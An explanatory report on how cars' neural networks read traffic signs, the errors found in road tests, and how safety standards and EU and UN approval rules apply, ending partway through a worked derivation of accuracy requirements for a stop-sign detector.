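# Assuring the safety of neural networks that read traffic signs, and the case for verifying them in parts

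## How cars read traffic signs and how they get them wrong

Traffic-sign recognition is the technology a vehicle uses to find road signs in camera images, identify their type and work out which ones apply to it. It reached ordinary cars in 2008, when the Opel and Vauxhall Insignia began to show drivers the round European speed-limit signs. Legislation has since brought it to almost every new car on sale. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when it goes over. Most of these systems depend on a camera.

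In modern systems, a neural network reads the traffic signs. It learned from labelled pictures instead of being programmed with a description of each sign, which makes it hard to show that it is safe enough to rely on. One proposal is to split the network into parts, each with a task small enough to specify and check separately. How much this would help depends partly on where the mistakes come from, and a fair number of them have little to do with the network that names the sign.

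### From camera to speed

A car recognises traffic signs in steps. Software first corrects the raw camera frame for lens distortion and exposure and rescales the pixel values. A detector then searches the frame for anything that looks like a sign and draws a box around it. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report that a sign 200 metres away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. A neural network called the classifier then takes the contents of the box as an image of one sign and assigns it a sign type (a class).

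A single frame is poor evidence, so a tracker links the boxes around a sign in successive frames and the system combines the readings. Perspective makes tracking difficult because a distant sign hardly moves in the picture for several seconds, then grows and moves quickly towards the edge as the car passes. Lazar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm run two motion models side by side, one for constant acceleration and one for constant jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Where the two predicted boxes overlap, the tracker keeps the one with the higher confidence.

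Most cars also compare the camera's reading with a limit stored in the navigation map, according to the motoring journalist Schwarzer in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*. The map can supply limits that are not shown on a numbered sign, such as the one that begins at a town boundary. But it can be out of date, because many cars receive new map data only every year and a half. When a roadworks sign shows 50 and the map holds 70, the software needs a rule for choosing between them.

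The system must also determine whether a sign applies to the car, because a real, legible and correctly classified sign may govern a different road. The Qualcomm pipeline discards signs that are more than 100 metres away (about 3.3 seconds of driving at 108 km/h) or seen from behind, and uses lane geometry to check whether a sign is close enough to the car's own road to be relevant.

Cars differ in how they use the speed limit they read. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of the European consumer safety-rating programme, distinguishes an information function that shows the limit, a warning function that alerts a speeding driver, and a control function that limits the car's speed. Intelligent adaptive cruise control takes its set speed from the displayed limit, with or without the driver's confirmation.

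### What the classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, 3,072 in all. The first layer of the network multiplies these values by stored numbers called weights, adds the products in many combinations, and sets any negative total to zero. The next layer does the same to the results. In convolutional networks, which are common in this field, a layer slides a small grid of weights across the whole picture, so a pattern that produces a strong response does so wherever it appears.

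The last layer gives one score per class. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If three classes, "30", "80" and "stop", get scores of 6, 4 and 1, the outputs are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, and the system reports "30". The 0.88 is only the result of this arithmetic, though it looks like a probability of being right, and a network can produce a high value for a wrong answer.

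Developers set the network's weights by training it on labelled images. For each image, they compute a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the output for the correct class, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty is 0.13 when that output is 0.88 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. They repeat this over a large collection such as the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has about 52,000 images in 43 classes.

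There are roughly 10 to the power 7,400 possible 32-by-32 colour images, and nobody has found a way to state which of them show a stop sign except by pointing at examples. A person can easily describe the sign as a red octagon with white letters, but each pixel holds only three brightness values. The same red paint produces different values at noon, at dusk, under sodium lamps and behind a wet windscreen. The octagon looks squashed when seen from the side, and becomes a blob at 10 by 10 pixels.

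Early systems used hand-made rules about colour, shape and edges. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, report that these systems needed much manual tuning and coped badly with changes of light, viewpoint and background. Learned features replaced the rules because they worked better, but labelled examples now take the place of a specification. A tester can check whether the network agrees with the labels on further pictures, but has no written definition of "stop sign" for checking it on all the others. Zhao and colleagues also warn that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real roads, where signs may be rare, blurred or foreign.

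### Four kinds of mistake

Car makers know many of the conditions in which their systems fail, and they describe some of them in the owner's manual. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists about thirty circumstances in which the feature may not work properly. They are in no particular order, but most fit into four groups.

Sometimes the car **misses a sign**. The causes Kia lists include fog, sun glare, shadow, a bent sign, and driving too fast for the system to recognise it. Sometimes the system can't recognise a whole type of sign. Schwarzer reports that a Tesla Model Y did not recognise the signs marking the start of a town.

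In a **wrong-class error**, the system finds the sign but misidentifies it. Kia warns that a minimum-speed sign may confuse the system, and that the system may read numbers or pictures on other signs as a speed limit.

An **invented sign** is a limit that the system reports where no road sign exists. In Schwarzer's example, the system misread a symbol on the tarpaulin of a truck trailer. The softmax helps explain this error because its outputs always add up to one, so a classifier trained only on sign classes divides that total among them even when the box contains an advertisement. Developers have to add a "none of these" class or a cut-off for the classifier to reject such a box.

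A car can read a sign correctly but apply it to the wrong road, for instance when the sign governs an exit lane or a parallel street. A Citroën C5 Aircross described in OKdiario's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it* held a 5 mph reading for more than three miles after it left a car park. A car can also apply a limit at the wrong time. The transport engineer Zheng (2026) recounts in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* that a Tesla in Queensland obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening. Zheng's team had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits.

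### The Thatcham road test

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published the most informative recent figures in June 2026. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its staff drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for more than three weeks, covering just over 4,500 miles of varied roads. They scored the speed limit each car displayed in two ways.

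| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Distance-based accuracy is the share of the total distance driven with the right limit on display. Event-based accuracy is the share of speed-limit changes at which the system shows the right limit. Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds and counted misread and missed limits among the failures, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Even the MG's distance-based accuracy exceeded the 90% that European approval requires, though the car was wrong at about one in four speed-limit changes.

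The two numbers differ because the distance measure weights each stretch of road by its length. Suppose a 45-mile trip has 40 miles of motorway followed by ten half-mile stretches through towns, each with a new limit. A car that gets the motorway right and five of the town limits wrong has shown the correct limit for 42.5 miles, or 94% of the distance, but has handled six of the eleven changes correctly, or 55%. Delay has a similar effect. A display that corrects itself three seconds after the sign counts as a failure for that change, but at motorway speed it has been wrong for only about 90 metres.

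Thatcham's figures give a rough estimate of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong over 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the speed limit changes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a third, so on average the MG was wrong after each failed change for at most a third of the typical distance between changes. For the BMW the figure is about a sixth. Either the failures fell mostly on short stretches or the cars often recovered before the next change, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals. The event score is the better guide to safety, since authorities tend to lower a limit where the danger rises, such as at a village, a school or a work site.

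Euro NCAP now uses both measures and defines an event more broadly. Its protocol counts a change in the limit the car displays as an event even if the legal limit has stayed the same, so a car loses points for detecting a sign that isn't there. A test that covered only changes in the legal limit could miss this error.

*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars at times displayed limits that do not exist on British roads (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). A simple filter could block these readings. Signs for 5 or 10 mph are common in car parks and on private land, so in some cases the car may have correctly read a sign that did not apply to the road, though this is unlikely to explain the 100 mph readings.

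Three cars make a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars.

### Which step failed

Thatcham scored the number shown on the dashboard, the final output of the chain, so an error could have come from the detector, the classifier, the map or the relevance step. The only causes on record concern the Tesla. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that it struggled in the countryside, where its map data was weaker, and with LED speed-limit signs. The trouble in the countryside points to the map. The problem with LED signs lies on the camera side, where either the detector or the classifier could have failed.

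A Belgian test comes closer to separating the steps. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with Tesla's supervised driving system. (Tesla then sold the system as Full Self-Driving and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026).) The car's screen showed both the signs it had recognised and the limit it took to be in force. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the screen often showed a correctly recognised 30 km/h sign alongside a limit of 50. The group's report compares the display to a passenger who insists, in nearly every 30 km/h zone, that the limit is 50. The test was short and run by an advocacy group, but the pattern is hard to blame on the classifier, because the screen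 showed that it had read the sign correctly. Something later in the chain overruled or ignored its output.

The Qualcomm results support the same conclusion. Lazar and colleagues report that their pipeline missed 0.49% of signs across 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries. Their rule for deciding whether a sign belongs to the car's road was right 76% of the time. It kept 89% of the relevant signs, but 36% of the signs it marked as relevant were not.

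Both figures come from a system that uses lidar (laser ranging) as well as a camera, whereas ordinary speed assistance has no lidar. The tracker recovered only 74% of signs on a separate set chosen for heavy traffic and frequent obstruction, so the 0.49% miss rate does not hold in all conditions. The 76% is for a geometric rule alone, which counts a sign as relevant if it stands within 5 metres of a lane and inside an outline drawn from the lane map. The full design adds a classifier that uses the sign's content. Even so, judging relevance looks much less reliable than detecting signs.

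No one has published a breakdown of how many sign-reading errors each processing step causes in a production car on the road. The limited evidence suggests that the dashboard would still show many wrong speed limits even if the classifier were perfect, so any claim about the whole system has to account for errors from the other steps.

### What a mistake costs

If the car only displays the speed limit on the dashboard, the driver can look at the road and disregard the number. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* points out that a limit shown too high can be dangerous, while one shown too low mostly frustrates the driver. But frustrated drivers switch the system off, and then it can't help prevent crashes. Al-Ani thinks this is already happening.

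When cruise control follows the signs, a misreading can change the car's speed. Euro NCAP expects such a system to adopt the new speed, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds of a change in the limit. A false reading of 10 mph on a fast road can cause sudden braking in front of other traffic, and a false reading of 100 can cause unwanted acceleration. The size of the errors therefore matters as much as their frequency. The BMW had the best scores, but Al-Ani told Auto Express that its errors were usually much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph.

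Regulators rely on the driver's ability to override cruise control by pressing a pedal. This offers less protection when the driver's information about the speed limit comes from the same faulty system. In the Belgian test, the Tesla averaged 44 km/h on the 30 km/h segments where it exceeded the limit, and it often displayed a limit of 50 to the driver. A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 44 km/h as at 30.

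Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person supervises all the time and can overrule the car. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver is not responsible while it does. At Level 4, it needs no driver to step in within a defined setting, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Schwarzer writes that from Level 3 upwards the car must observe every speed limit correctly. The BMW's one failure in ten changes irritates an attentive driver, but without such a driver nobody would catch that failure or a missed stop sign.

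### Three terms from safety engineering

When a car misreads signs and its owner takes it to a dealer, the diagnostic computer may well find no failed camera, broken sensor or error code, as OKdiario describes. Safety engineers call this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning a dangerous limit of a system that is working as built, such as misreading signs in fog. Most of the items on Kia's list are functional insufficiencies. Repairs do not fix them, and traditional car safety methods, which were developed for parts that break, do not find them.

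Whether a sign reader's limitation is dangerous depends on where the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a sign reader, it must include the country, because signs differ between countries. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries, then ran it on their worldwide collection, which was recorded with the same sensor configuration. Its average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.38.

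A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a claim, for example that the cruise control of a certain model will not set a speed above the legal limit on German motorways in daylight. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones about the detector, the classifier, the map and the relevance step, and supports each with tests, proofs or field data. The wording of a claim determines which evidence is relevant. The BMW's 98.39% supports a claim about how much of a journey the driver spends with the right number on display, but a claim about what happens at the village boundary has to be based on the 90.3%.

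## Which standards and approval rules apply

Engineering standards and approval rules both apply to a sign reader. The standards describe how to develop and check a safe system. They are voluntary, although car makers commonly write them into contracts with their suppliers. Approval rules are law, and in Europe a manufacturer can't sell a new type of car until an authority has certified that it complies. Consumer-rating programmes run further tests, which have no legal force but influence buyers.

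The standards cover any electronics or software that could cause harm, and the laws mostly concern the speed limit shown on the dashboard or the behaviour of the whole car. None of these rules is about the classifier alone, so the manufacturer has to work out what they imply for it.

### ISO 26262 and integrity levels

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. In a sign reader, for example, a faulty memory chip might corrupt one of the network's weights, or a programming mistake might swap the red and blue values of every pixel.

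Engineers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. They rate how badly the hazard could injure someone (severity, up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure, up to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (controllability, up to 3). The standard has a table for combining the ratings, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

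A higher level requires stricter development, with more thorough testing and more independent review. For level D, the standard also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation, but it has no such figure for misread signs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned.

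The standard's software methods also fit a neural network poorly. Testers of ordinary code measure how many of a program's statements and branches their tests run. The program that runs a network is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, so one picture of a stop sign runs nearly all of it. The weights determine the behaviour that matters, and this measure does not cover them.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of the new Part 8, which deals with supporting processes such as verification and change management. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the whole new edition would be published in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needs to cover. The draft exempts systems already in production or development when the new edition appears, but covers later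 alterations to systems in production. A manufacturer that retrains an old classifier may therefore have to apply the new edition.

### ISO 21448 and misreadings without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with functional insufficiencies. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limit of the system into dangerous behaviour, such as an LED sign that the camera can't read or a number on a truck's tarpaulin. When they know a situation is hazardous, they improve the system, restrict its use or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous situations, by driving and simulation, until they have reason to believe that few are left.

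This standard fits most of the errors that sign readers make. The list in Kia's owner's manual is in effect a public record of known triggering conditions. The search for unknown conditions is harder to finish because, without a written definition of a stop sign, nobody can list all the ways a picture of one might mislead the network.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes ISO 21448 as applying where safety depends on sensors and algorithms for awareness of the surroundings, especially in emergency interventions and in driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. A display that only informs the driver is Level 0, so it is at the edge of that scope.

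### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both older standards to parts of a car that use AI, and it covers faults as well as insufficiencies. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and already lists it as due for revision.

Its table of contents follows the order of the life cycle. Engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle under two other standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Clause 7 covers managing AI safety, including the repeated cycles of training, testing and retraining. Clause 9 covers deriving requirements for the AI system from vehicle-level requirements, with sections on defining the input space, restricting wrong outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. For a sign classifier, the input space would cover the countries, sign types, image sizes and lighting,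 and a restriction on outputs might limit how often the network reads a 30 as an 80.

Clause 10 covers the choice of technology and architecture. Clause 11 sets out a separate life cycle for the data, in which developers analyse a dataset's effects on safety, write requirements for it, and design, collect, check and maintain it. This reflects the use of labelled pictures in place of a specification, so a collection with no snow-covered signs has a design error.

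Clause 12 covers testing the AI component on its own, then testing its integration, then validating the safety of the complete AI system. Clause 13 covers analysis of what could cause dangerous errors, based partly on the test results. Clause 14 calls for field data after the car goes on sale, a periodic check that the safety argument still holds, and a procedure for retraining and reapproval. Clause 15 covers confidence in the software tools that developers use to build and train the network. The evidence from all these steps supports the assurance argument in Clause 8.

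### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open on architecture

The document does not specify whether to use one network or several. ISO explains in the introduction that applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Clause 10 gives examples of architectural measures, and Annex G adds about fifteen pages of them, but the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and contains no requirements. According to ISO's summary, the document also does not focus on the details of any specific method, such as deep neural networks. A developer may choose a single classifier or a set of modules, but has to justify the choice.

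Annex F concerns identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. Under ISO 26262, a software unit is the smallest piece of a program that engineers specify and test separately. In an undivided classifier, a unit could be a single layer, but nobody can write down what that layer is supposed to do. A concept module that detects whether a sign has a red border is a more natural unit because a person can state its task.

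The introduction also states that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology. It refers to a classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions. The classification considers how complex the problem is and how well existing standards apply. If developers split the classifier, the last step could be an ordinary table that converts "red border, round, digits 3 and 0" into a sign type. Existing software methods can handle such a table, but the modules that process the pixels would still need full assurance as AI components.

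### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its first edition appeared in 2020 and its third in 2023. It requires developers to write a safety case, lists the topics that the case must address, and calls for an independent assessment. It also requires developers to define indicators and track them after the vehicle enters service, so that they notice when an assumption turns out to be false.

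Under the standard, a developer who claims that its car obeys stop signs would have to explain how often the classifier can miss one, what else would stop the car, and how the company would find out if its estimate of this rate was wrong. The standard doesn't prescribe a network design or a pass mark for reading signs.

### The European test for speed assistance

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 makes intelligent speed assistance compulsory, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the performance rules. The September 2023 version of the delegated regulation requires three tests of how well a car determines the speed limit.

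The first test uses signs that show a number. An independent testing body chooses at least three different ones, including an electronic sign, and places them where the car's map has no record of them. The car must display each limit correctly no later than two seconds after it passes the sign. This is the closest the law comes to testing the classifier, because the car can't get the limits from its map. But three signs are a small sample. A system with an 80% chance of reading each sign correctly would pass a test of three signs, each driven past once, about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). For the other signs with numbers in the official catalogue, the manufacturer submits documents.

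The second test repeats the first with signs that imply a limit without stating it, such as the sign for the end of a restriction. The third is a 400 km drive on public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route. The car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

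These thresholds allow a lot of error. Suppose the route has 100 km of urban roads, 100 km of country roads and 200 km of motorway. A car that is wrong for 20 km in town and 20 km in the country, but perfect on the motorway, is right for 360 of the 400 km, exactly 90%, and passes. The regulation has no threshold for event-based accuracy, which was the MG's weak point in Thatcham's test.

The rules also leave out many of the conditions that cause misreadings. They cover only signs that are undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least one second, and they exclude blinding sun, fog, heavy rain and snow. The system does not have to handle speed limits that depend on the time of day or the weather. It may assume the most common condition, so a car that ignores the hours on a school-zone sign can still comply.

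The 90% applies to the camera and the map together, and the regulation does not require a camera if another method works. Van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025) write in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* that suppliers of the separate parts still face growing pressure to demonstrate the quality of those parts. They warn that without an agreed method, assessors may reach different results for digital maps.

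The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. The system must maintain its reliability for 14 years, and the manufacturer must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. The owner's manual must explain that the driver remains responsible for obeying the actual speed limit.

### The AI Act's exception for cars

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives makers of high-risk AI systems duties that include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Few of the Act's provisions apply directly to type-approved vehicles, even though a network that can change a car's speed seems to be high-risk.

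Annex I of the Act lists European product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, the Act applies together with the product law, as the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) confirm. The vehicle-approval laws, including Regulation 2019/2144, are in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act with this year's amendments, shows that only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to Section B products, plus three articles on test environments that apply under certain conditions. None of these articles contains the high-risk duties.

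The Act instead affects cars through future vehicle rules. Some of the articles that do apply amend the vehicle laws, so the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI in safety components. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties begin for AI built into products. Little will change directly on that day for the maker of a sign reader in an ordinary car.

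### Rules for cars without a driver

The EU has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* originally covered vehicles operating in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

The regulation separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detections, fog, rain and shadows. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide safety in the same way, but the regulation is legally binding. The manufacturer must document how it verified that the vehicle respects traffic rules and is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. A classifier's misreading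 of a sign in fog therefore falls within the approval authority's remit, whereas the speed-assistance tests do not cover fog.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar content and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

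Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it should take effect in about a month, but the UN's formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require a driverless system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to comply with traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to support this with a safety case and an audited safety management system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global technical regulation avoids a single pass-or-fail performance metric. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that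 the drafts rely less on strict pass-mark tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). There is therefore no required accuracy for reading stop signs, and a manufacturer has to derive a figure from the duty to obey traffic law and then defend it.

The regulations allow undivided networks, but this may change. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the paper raises concerns that these systems' decisions are hard to understand, their results are hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposed that the working group first identify the issues and then decide whether such systems need their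 own requirements. An undivided sign classifier poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If it reads 30 as 80, investigators have no intermediate result, such as a wrongly read digit, from which to work out where the error began.

The United States has so far kept to voluntary guidance. Its road-safety agency began updating that guidance in July 2026 and is accepting comments until July 2027. The update may include a chapter on the safety case.

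### Two consumer tests

Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, test speed assistance in very different ways. The Euro NCAP criteria below come from the November 2024 draft of its 2026 protocol, which was still open to minor changes. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) is a draft from June.

| | EU road test | Euro NCAP | IIHS draft |
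|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Public roads, 400 km | Public roads in several countries, at least 2,000 km | Closed track |
| Light | Day and night | Day and night | Daylight |
| Correct by distance | At least 90% | Over 80% | No criterion |
| Correct by event | No criterion | Over 80% | No criterion |
| Result | Pass or fail | Up to 4 points | Undecided |

Euro NCAP awards two points for each of its two accuracy criteria, by distance and by event. On Thatcham's figures, the BMW and the Tesla would earn all four points, while the MG, with 74.3% by event, would earn only the two for distance. This is a rough guide because Euro NCAP drives its own route. Its distance threshold is lower than the legal one, but its route is at least five times as long and crosses borders, where signs differ. Euro NCAP also offers up to two points for recognising conditional limits, such as those that apply in rain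 or at certain hours. The law lets manufacturers ignore these limits.

The IIHS test assesses sign reading much less thoroughly. In its main recognition test, a car drives past two clean, full-size signs, starting with the higher limit, and repeats the run three times. The signs are at least 500 feet apart on a straight, flat track, and the test takes place in good weather. The track has no exit lanes, car parks or truck tarpaulins to cause a wrong reading. IIHS chose a track so that its testers would not have to speed on public roads, which makes sense for a test of warnings. The rest of the protocol checks whether the system switches itself on at every start and how it warns a driver who exceeds a limit of 25 or 45 mph. IIHS will settle the rating system after a first round of tests.

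### The same network in two cars

Suppose a supplier sells the same trained classifier to two customers in the EU. The first uses it in a car that displays the speed limit and beeps when the driver exceeds it. The second uses it in a driverless taxi that serves part of a city. In either car, the network might read a 30 sign as 80.

If a fault causes the error, ISO 26262 applies, and the required level depends largely on controllability. For the taxi, engineers would probably choose the highest rating on all three scales, because the error could kill a pedestrian, the taxi passes speed-limit signs on almost every trip, and nobody on board can correct the error. The ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. In the car with the display, the driver can see the street and controls the pedals. A team might rate controllability at 0, so that no level applies, or at 1, which gives a sum of 8 and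 level B, depending on how far it trusts drivers to disregard a wrong number. The level is assigned to the hazard, and the classifier inherits it unless the design shares it with an independent part.

| Rule | Warning display | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No level, or up to B | Level D |
| ISO 21448 | At the edge of its scope | Applies fully |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Applies if the network has a safety requirement | Applies |
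| UL 4600 | Outside its scope | Applies |
| Regulation 2021/1958 | Three reading tests, 90% by distance | May be inactive while the car drives itself |
| Regulation 2022/1426 | Outside its scope | Approval required |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Outside its scope | Not yet in force |
| AI Act | No direct high-risk duties | No direct high-risk duties |

The first four rows are voluntary for both customers. A car that steers and sets its own speed under supervision falls between the two cars. The UN rules for such driver-assistance systems leave responsibility with the driver and allow for the system failing to recognise some conditions.

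The only legal accuracy threshold in the table, 90%, applies to the first car, whose driver can correct the mistake. It does not apply to the taxi, because Regulation 2021/1958 lets speed assistance switch off when an automated system controls the speed. The taxi's maker must instead show that the whole vehicle obeys traffic law, including in fog and rain if it operates in them. The supplier's approval results from the first car would be of little use for this, because they cover only a few undamaged signs and include a distance score that partly reflects the map.

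## Turning hazards into numerical requirements

To set a limit on missed stop signs, engineers start from the hazard and work down to something they can measure on a network. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, worked through these steps for the British Standards Institution in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). He uses the example of stop signs seen by a self-driving car's camera, and derives a pass mark for the network. The numbers are illustrations, not recommendations, but the example is detailed enough to test.

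### From missed signs to three requirements

The hazard is that the car drives past a stop sign without stopping. A safety analysis of the whole vehicle sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs the car will encounter over the same distance gives the maximum permissible probability of missing each sign. Hawkins doesn't give a value for either number. If the analysis permitted one miss per 1,000 miles and the car encountered 500 stop signs over that distance, the maximum probability would be 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

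The network, however, works on single video frames, so it has many chances to detect a sign as the car approaches. The designers decide how many frames must contain a detection before the car acts, and how far from the sign the car must be when it has them. That distance depends on the top speed and the worst braking they assume. At a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, for example, a car travelling at just under 80 km/h can stop within 80 metres. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements (SR).

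| | Requirement | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 m | The car fails to stop |
| SR2 | Limit false detections where there is no stop sign, with a figure of 99% per frame | The car stops for nothing and another hits it from behind |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position | The car obeys a sign meant for another road |

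Hawkins does not show how SR1's figure of 95% of frames follows from a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, fills this kind of gap with a "linking expression". This is a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors, given the error rates in single frames.

### What 95% of frames permits

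At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames a second. SR1 allows the network to miss the sign in 5% of these frames, an average of eight or nine per sign. If every sign loses eight or nine scattered frames, the car will stop at all of them. But a network can also meet SR1 by detecting nineteen of every twenty signs in every frame and never detecting the other. Assuming 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, that car would drive past 25 of them, whereas the analysis permitted one.

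Counting frames also gives more weight to slow approaches, much as distance-based accuracy gives more weight to motorways. A car that queues for a minute in clear view of a stop sign records 1,800 easy frames. Under SR1, these allow another 90 missed frames elsewhere, which is half the frames in an approach at 50 km/h.

Under *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), testers must decide whether an isolated missed frame counts as an error, since it may not affect the driving. They must also choose whether to time a detection from when the camera took the picture or from when the result reached the software that acts on it. With a processing delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h is 2.8 metres closer to the sign by the later time.

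### The limit on false detections

The wording of SR2 is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Most likely Hawkins means that the network must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one. Taken literally, the wording would permit false detections in up to 99% of these frames, which can't be the intention. It could also mean that the network must never report a non-existent sign with a confidence above 0.99, but then the network could report any number of them at 0.98.

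One per cent of frames is 18 a minute, or more than 1,000 an hour. A system that waits for several detections before acting will ignore them if they are scattered. But if all 18 come in a row, they last 0.6 seconds and could pass for a real sign, so the car might brake for a phantom stop sign once a minute. Hawkins mentions that a system may also check a detection against its GPS location, which would catch some of these errors.

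*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians in a simulator, is stricter and limits false detections to 0.1% per image. The reason is controllability, since drivers can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

### Recall, precision and mean average precision

Hawkins next converts the three safety requirements into machine learning requirements (MLRs) for the network. These use the standard score for object detectors, which Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues define step by step in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025).

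A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. Testers count a box as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. They measure the overlap as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 20 pixels square and one lies 5 pixels to the side of the other, they share 300 pixels and cover 500, which gives 0.6, above a common cut-off of 0.5.

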